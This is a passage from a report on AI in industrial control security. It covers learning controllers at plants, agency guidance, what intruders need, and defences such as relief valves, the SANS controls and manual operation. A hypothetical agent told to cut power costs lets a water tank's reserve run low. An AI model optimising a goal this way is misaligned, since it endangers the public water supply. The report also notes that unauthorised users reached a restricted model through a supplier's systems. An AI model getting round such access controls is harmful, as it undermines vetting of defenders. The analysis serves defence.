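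Two other projects are at an earlier stage. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe software from the French grid operator RTE that lets agents set up and run studies in a simulator under human supervision. They call it a first step. *AgentiGrid* (2026) reports that an agent matched a human engineer's simulation results in all 120 sessions, but on a relatively simple task.

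The simulators supply much of the knowledge, as the solver does in VeraGrid-Agent, so these projects provide little evidence of how well a language model could run a grid on its own.

| System | Source of its knowledge | What it could do | Human supervision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Thousands of sensors and millions of examples | Change cooling settings within a narrowed range | Operators set limits and could take over | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
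| Google server floor | Three hours of live trials and the floor's layout | Adjust fans and valves within a safe range | Unclear | Lower running costs than a model trained on a week of records |
| Two commercial buildings | Under a year of records, then daily experience | Choose 12 settings under 59 rules | Managers and engineers revised the rules | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Yokkaichi column | A simulator built from plant data | Adjust two valves within fixed limits | Six months of approving each change, then power to stop it | About 40% less steam |
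| Greek grid assistant | Training on text, with a digital twin to consult | Run approved analysis tools | Approval for actions with side effects | 93.7% of runs succeeded |

### Learning from simulators, records and text

A simulator lets software try a huge number of actions, including dangerous ones, without affecting the plant. But the software learns how the simulator behaves, so a mistake in the simulator can become a mistake in the policy it learns. Someone also has to build the simulator, usually from data that only the plant's owner has.

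A plant's records describe the real process, but they show only the results of actions already taken. The conventional controller in Luo and colleagues' buildings followed fixed rules and never changed many of its settings, so software trained on its records often ignored those settings in its predictions. The predictions still looked accurate because nothing in the records contradicted them. This limitation of records probably also explains why Lazic and colleagues' software learned more from three hours of deliberate experiments than from a week of records.

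The invented town's water tank has this problem too. At average demand, it takes 4 hours to fill from 2 metres to 4 and 6 hours 40 minutes to fall back to 2, so a year of records would cover about 800 cycles. Software could use those records to learn exactly how the tank behaves between those levels, but would learn almost nothing about what happens above 4 metres.

Language models learn mainly from text. Manuals and textbooks rarely contain a particular site's figures, but someone can give the model the site's documents or a simulator. Otherwise, the model has to guess the figures or learn them by changing something and watching the result.

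### Why a policy may not work elsewhere

Suppose software at the town's tank learns to run the pump for three hours whenever the level falls to 2 metres. At average demand, this adds 150 cubic metres and raises the level to 3.5 metres. A neighbouring town has the same pump and demand, and its tank is the same height but has half the floor area. The same policy would raise the level there by 3 metres, to the rim.

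Real sites differ in many more ways. Luo and colleagues adapted an approach that had worked in Google's data centres, where demand for cooling is fairly stable. Demand in their buildings changed with the number of people inside, and the software had to coordinate several chillers. They used the same algorithm at both sites, but it had to learn from each site's data.

A policy can also stop fitting the site where it was learned. Temperature sensors drift, and chillers lose efficiency as deposits build up, then abruptly regain it when they are cleaned. Luo and colleagues retrained their software every day partly to keep up with such changes.

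### Experimenting on a working plant

Learning on a live plant is usually slow because it can go only as fast as the process itself. The software in the commercial buildings received a new set of readings every five minutes, or about 300 a day. Some decisions took much longer to test. The chillers' starting order, for example, could change only every few weeks, so the team left it out of the trial.

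The server floor was a favourable case because conditions there responded quickly enough for the software to act every 30 seconds, and because the software could experiment with dozens of cooling units at once. The town has only one tank, and each cycle takes almost 11 hours.

Operators also notice experiments. During the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, the operators there phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the software, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They knew about the trial and could watch the software work within agreed limits. Operators who saw unexplained valve movements outside such a trial would have more reason to investigate.

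### When an authorised agent makes a mistake

An authorised agent can cause harm without breaking in, because its owner has already given it access to the equipment and to the plant data that an intruder would have to steal. A person who gives it a badly chosen goal may be able to cause an accident without expertise in either computers or the industrial process.

Suppose the town lets an agent decide when to run the pump and tells it to reduce the electricity bill. Power is cheaper at night, and a year of records contains no pump failure. The agent fills the tank overnight and lets the level fall to 1 metre during the day. One afternoon, the pump fails at that level, with 100 cubic metres of water left in the tank, enough for 3 hours and 20 minutes at average demand. The old rule would have started the pump at 2 metres, so a failure at that point would have given the staff twice as long to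 fix it.

The agent followed its instructions, and no safeguard stopped it because the float switch and the alarm protect only against too much water. An experienced operator would probably have kept a reserve of water without thinking of it as a rule. Luo and colleagues had the same difficulty with their building managers' unwritten limits.

Human supervisors may not catch such an error. The operators at Yokkaichi later said they had learned from valve movements no human would have tried. But it can be hard to tell an unfamiliar action that saves steam from one that is wrong, especially for staff who are used to the software being right.

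### What the agencies ask of operators

The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, address these risks in joint guidance on AI in OT, which they wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. Its four principles are that owners should understand AI's particular risks, decide whether a plant has a good reason to use it, set up rules and testing for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

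The agencies ask owners to test AI away from the working plant first, and to limit how much it controls equipment without a human in the loop. They want owners to define safe limits in advance and return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI performs badly. They also advise sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI does not need a permanent connection into that network.

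The agencies are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can produce plausible but false information. They note that language models are typically used in business systems, while other kinds of machine learning are more common closer to the equipment.

The agencies acknowledge that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. False alarms can distract operators, and long reliance on AI can erode the skills they need to run the plant by hand. The agencies therefore ask owners to keep training staff in manual operation and to teach them to check the AI against other sensors or their own observations. Manual operation also helps during attacks. Ukrainian crews used it to restore power, and Minnesota towns used it to keep their water running.

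The guidance is voluntary. At Yokkaichi, ENEOS Materials followed much of it, including testing off the plant, a long period of human approval and independent safety systems. That took well over a year for two valves, and companies in a hurry to cut costs may be tempted to skip some of it.

### How much of this applies to an intruder

An intruder would not necessarily need as much data or preparation as these developers did, because disturbing a process is a different task from running it well. The software in the commercial buildings had to satisfy 83 rules and save energy for three months, while someone who only wanted to interrupt the cooling could do it by breaking one of those rules, perhaps without knowing it existed. Similarly, the attackers who stopped the treatment plant in Braham did not need a policy for running it.

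But some effects an attacker might choose may require knowledge that these controllers lacked. Their developers kept them within normal conditions and left emergencies to safety systems and staff. An attacker who wanted to damage equipment would need to know how it behaves outside those conditions and how the safety systems would respond. Records of normal operation contain little about either, and the attacker could not ask the plant's engineers.

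Slow, hidden sabotage is closer to what the authorised systems do. Stuxnet's makers, for example, had to keep the process looking normal for months. For that kind of attack, the work at Yokkaichi may be a reasonable guide to how hard it is to learn how a process responds, though Yokogawa's engineers did not have to hide anything.

Authorised AI could also make an intruder's preparation easier. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting a plant's operating data in one place lets attackers plan a more targeted physical effect, and that some of the data may remain in a model trained on it. A simulator would be even more useful to steal. Stuxnet's makers probably had to build their own copy of the process, but an intruder at a plant with a good simulator might find one on the company's computers. The simulator would still cover only the equipment and conditions that the engineers chose to model,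 which at Yokkaichi meant one column.

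## Defences that hold when the attacker knows the plant

A stolen simulator or set of drawings makes some of a plant's protections much less effective, while others work as well as before. Owners can tell them apart by assuming that an attacker, or an AI agent working for one, already has every document about the site.

### Which protections depended on ignorance

ICS-CERT (2016) recalled that people once considered control systems largely "hack proof" because the systems used obscure protocols, were separate from office networks and had physical protection. Of these defences, only the obscure protocols depend on the attacker's ignorance. Physical protection, such as a locked door, still works against someone who has the floor plan.

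| Protection at the tank | What complete knowledge of the site gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled values in the PLC | The meaning of every value, which removes the protection |
| Alarm and operator | The hours when nobody is watching |
| Login that also needs a code from the operator's phone | Little, unless the attacker gets the phone or tricks the operator |
| Float switch | The height at which it acts, but no way to turn it off remotely |
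| Hand switch at the pump | Little, because staff can still use it |

Obscurity protects industrial systems less than it once did. *AI has ended the assumption* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a SANS survey on AI threats in which 44% of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as a way in for attackers, up from 33% a year earlier. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, argues that owners can no longer assume an obscure device is safe because nobody is likely to find it, though he found that the ways in were largely the same as the year before. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security makes a similar point about rare equipment in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). He says attackers once had little reason to study a system that only a dozen sites used, but that doing so now takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM",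 which is a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

Attackers are also studying plants without any known help from AI. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports Dragos's finding that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 collecting configuration and alarm files to learn how processes work. A defence that depends on attackers not knowing the plant was therefore already weakening against patient groups.

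### Starting from what must never happen

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed a method that assumes a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. Its staff had spent years finding and fixing weaknesses in energy systems and concluded that nobody could fix them all. They wanted "a physical backstop" to limit the harm from an attack (Oberhaus 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*).

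The method has four steps. The owner chooses the operations that must not fail, then maps the equipment and systems those operations depend on. Next, the team works out how an attacker could cause the worst outcome and what information the attacker would need. Finally, engineers remove or interrupt the digital routes to that outcome, if possible by changing the plant itself.

Suppose the town decides that its worst outcome is a burst in the pipe between the pump and the tank, which would take a week to repair. The pipe normally runs at 4 bar and can withstand 10. If a valve at the top closed while the pump was running, through a fault or on someone's command, the pressure could reach 13. Besides improving the PLC's password or adding an alarm, the town could fit a mechanical relief valve. A spring holds this valve shut until the pressure reaches 8 bar, when the water pushes it open and runs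 off into a drain.

An attacker who knows the 8 bar setting can't change it over a network, because the spring has no connection to one. Changing it takes a tool and a trip to the pump house. The engineers still have to choose a valve large enough to release everything the pump can deliver, or the pressure could keep rising after the valve opens. Someone also has to test the valve, since it can seize just as a float switch can stick.

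The relief valve protects the pipe but not the water supply. While water runs into the drain, none reaches the tank, and a tank filled to 4 metres lasts about 13 hours at average demand. Instead of a week's repair, the town has a problem that staff can solve by opening the upper valve by hand. Physical safeguards usually prevent damage by stopping or diverting the process, so an attacker who only wants an interruption may set one off on purpose. A spring also cannot replace lost readings, which Plymouth had to manage without.

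Limits in software are cheaper and more flexible. Hoffman recommends several for plants where AI sends settings to controllers, including rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast a value can change and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes. These measures could matter at many sites, because 26% of the AI systems in operational use could write to control systems and respondents were unsure about another 26%. But an intruder who can rewrite the software may be able to remove the limits, as someone did at an American site in 2026. A safeguard is therefore stronger if it shares no computer or network with the equipment it protects.

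Most of the evidence for INL's method comes from INL itself. Oberhaus, writing for the laboratory, calls an early trial with the utility Florida Power and Light a success but gives no measurements. INL has since run more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence sites. In one, a natural gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline narrowed its concern to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. This suggests that the method helps owners decide where to spend money. The evidence doesn't show how often the resulting changes have stopped an attack, which would be hard to measure because serious attacks are rare.

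### The five SANS controls

Most plants can't replace every digital control with a mechanical one, so they also need to make intrusions harder and detect them sooner. Lee and Conway (2022) analysed attacks on industrial companies and chose five measures for SANS in *The Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls*. They criticised existing guidance for focusing on prevention, which left many organisations spending as little as 5% of their resources on detecting attacks, operating during them and recovering from them.

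The first control is an incident response plan written for the plant. Lee and Conway suggest rehearsing the response to two or three attacks that have happened in the same industry and to one consequence that the staff fear. The rehearsals show what information staff would need in an emergency, which guides the other four controls.

One of their examples shows why this preparation is useful even without an attacker. A gas turbine that was down for maintenance started by itself, and plant staff couldn't explain it. The owner and an outside response team, who had already planned how to work together, traced the command to a new touch screen set to high brightness and found that a moth had landed on it. At the Saudi refinery and the smaller Polish heat plant, by contrast, the first explanation was innocent but wrong.

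The second control, a defensible architecture, divides the plant's network into sections with as few connections as possible, so that defenders can watch or cut each connection. Lee and Conway consider complete isolation unrealistic almost everywhere except nuclear power plants. The third is continuous monitoring with tools that can interpret industrial protocols. The fourth is secure remote access, including multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The fifth is fixing the software weaknesses that matter most. Lee and Conway estimate that only about 4% of the weaknesses found in industrial systems each year need immediate action. Most attacks on OT don't need to exploit a software weakness, since an intruder can misuse functions the plant requires.

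### When reconnaissance takes hours

Attackers' reconnaissance of a network and plant has traditionally given defenders time. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and INL studied 27 publicly disclosed incidents from 2000 to 2022. The intruders spent an average of 185 days inside, and about 83% of the traces they left came from the preparatory phase, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026).

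Suppose a utility reviews its logs once a month. An intruder who stays for 185 days faces about six reviews, any of which might reveal the intrusion. If an AI agent shortens the stay to three days, there is only about a one in ten chance that a review takes place during it, so the same monthly reviews are much less likely to reveal the intrusion.

Separated networks and strong authentication keep their value when the attacker knows the plant, because they work by denying access. Learning how a pump behaves doesn't give an intruder a route to its controller or the login code on an operator's phone. Authentication is especially important because stolen logins are common. Dragos found that ransomware groups, which disable computers and demand payment, most often entered industrial companies through remote access services, frequently with a real user's login, according to Infosecurity Magazine's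 *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* (2026).

Monitoring has to become faster to stay useful. In SANS's main 2026 survey of industrial security, organisations detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Unless the process itself is slow, a day is far too long if an agent can reach the controllers in 16 minutes, as one did in Booz Allen's laboratory. However, monitoring can also catch intruders who know the plant. Lee and Conway think defenders could have spotted Triton from changes to equipment that matched no approved maintenance work, and even an expert intruder would have had to make those changes.

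The evidence is stronger for some of these controls than for others. Authentication has the best support from the failed attacks described earlier, since the Monterrey intruder could not get past a gateway's login and some of the tools in the Polish attack stopped after one failed attempt. For monitoring, the SANS survey reports that dedicated OT detection tools found 38% of the year's incidents, more than any other method, but a survey can't count incidents that nobody found. Lee and Conway write that multi-factor authentication significantly reduces attackers' options, but they give no figure. Their advice to use all five controls together rests on expert judgment, and nobody appears to have tested the full set. Lee also runs Dragos, which sells monitoring, and SANS sells training.

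### Manual operation as a policy

The ability to run a plant by hand is a defence that doesn't depend on any network. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand within hours, despite the attackers' efforts to delay them.

Many plant owners assume they can fall back on manual operation but haven't checked. In the SANS survey, every security chief who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over its office network, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. SANS also asked 696 practitioners, including the people who would have to run the plant by hand. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% did not know. The group of security chiefs was smaller, so the exact percentages matter less than the disagreement.

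The staff time needed for manual operation depends on the process. The town's tank takes almost 11 hours to fill and empty at average demand, so one person could start and stop the pump in four or five visits a day. Watching the tank constantly would mean covering 168 hours a week, which takes more than four full-time workers, before allowing for holidays or illness. Refinery staff have much less time to react, and the refinery may have no safe manual mode except shutting down.

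Manual operation can be demanding. After ransomware disabled the SCADA system at a water plant in Minot, North Dakota, operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours while colleagues rebuilt the system, according to OKDiario's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous* (2026), which is a weak source for the details. The plant serves about 80,000 people.

Staff also need practice. The security chiefs said plant managers and frontline operators had to take part in only 58% of their exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security staff. SANS recommends testing recovery plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Among organisations that tested their plans annually and fully included OT in them, 46% expected to restore their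 most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are predictions, and organisations with more money may be better at both testing and recovering.

### Small utilities and the programmes of 2026

A utility needs staff to follow the advice so far. FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) reports that about 90% of American water utilities serve fewer than 3,300 people. Small utilities typically have one to three technical employees and depend heavily on contractors, according to Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official cited in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). An employee who already maintains the pumps and tests the water can't also monitor the network all night.

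Governments, AI companies and industry groups announced several assistance programmes in 2026. On 31 August, the White House and Texas launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that gives water utilities free assessments, repairs and security tools. The announcement did not include the number of utilities taking part, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*. eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* questions whether small utilities can maintain the improvements once the donated help ends.

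Other federal support has shrunk. *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the Trump administration had cut CISA's funding and staff and proposed further cuts. In August, the American Water Works Association asked Congress to pay for cyber security training and to consider an independent body that would write minimum requirements for the sector (AWWA, 2026).

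AI companies have promised the largest sums, mostly as access to their own products. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised model access, training and technical support for essential services around the world, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to state, local and tribal governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government. In October, Anthropic also started a programme to build Claude into the products of companies that serve infrastructure operators, with Hitachi as a founding partner (Hitachi, 2026).

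Accenture, Dragos and SANS put together about $10 million to give up to 500 small utilities free equipment, software, training and help with installation (Greig, 2026, *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*). That is about $20,000 per utility. More than 50,000 organisations are eligible (Accenture, 2026), so the first phase can reach at most 1% of them. The programme does at least provide people to install the tools, which model credits alone do not.

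The results reported so far are mostly counts of activity. Dragos's earlier free programme had reached more than 100 utilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations a restricted model to look for software flaws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. A small town benefits from these findings only when its suppliers fix their products and somebody installs the updates. Such fixes also do little for a controller that is open to the internet with a weak password. None of these programmes has published evidence that its participants suffer fewer or shorter outages, although most are only a few months old.

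### Keeping plant documents secret

Owners could also try to keep attackers ignorant by restricting access to drawings, configuration files and controller programs. This makes the most sense for facts about a single site, since a language model can't supply details from a drawing that was never public. Restricting access also takes fairly little effort, since an owner can begin by removing old copies from email and asking contractors to return theirs.

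Secrecy can't protect knowledge that is already public. Protocol standards and product manuals have been widely copied, and models have learned from many of them. Doc McConnell of Finite State, a security company, told Alspach that AI can help attackers assemble documentation. Plants also change slowly, so a drawing stolen five years ago may still be accurate. And in PLCBench, agents without any drawings learned enough by experimenting to control some processes. Secrecy therefore does little to keep protocol knowledge from attackers, but it can still delay an attacker who needs plant knowledge. No one knows how long that delay would be, and the advice to keep plant details secret rests on expert judgement.

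Too much secrecy would also hurt defenders. In the SANS survey, 68% of organisations said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk. Thieves can't steal knowledge that exists only in an employee's head, but the plant loses it when that employee retires. It is probably better to write it down, store the record away from the office network, and keep a paper copy that staff can reach when the computers fail.

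### Limiting powerful models to vetted defenders

AI companies have applied a similar idea to their models. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations and in October introduced three levels of access for security teams that meet its requirements, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026). The aim is to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, supports such programmes if defenders can also sort and fix the weaknesses the models find.

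This head start may be short. Nikesh Arora, the head of Palo Alto Networks, predicted in April that sophisticated attack capability would be available within months to anyone who could pay for computing, as POWER's *Project Glasswing* reports. CSIS notes that users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and no company can recall a model that people have already downloaded. In Frenos's planning tests, one open-weight model outscored three frontier models. Access restrictions can also fail. OKDiario, citing Bloomberg, reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a supplier's systems.

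The objection about public knowledge also applies here, though less directly. Restricting a model denies attackers its skill and speed, but the manuals it would use remain available to everyone. The Monterrey intruder used a commercial model to read public documentation, so limiting only the most powerful models would not have prevented the intrusion.

Vetting also has drawbacks for defenders. Duke Energy and other American power companies asked for access for months before Anthropic granted it in late summer, Infobae reports. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for all of Glasswing's roughly 200 partner organisations while it worked with the US government to restore access, according to Cyber Security News (2026). A large utility can assign staff to apply for access and cope with an interruption. A town with one technician may never apply, and would probably gain more from a controller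 that outsiders can't connect to and a pump it can run by hand.
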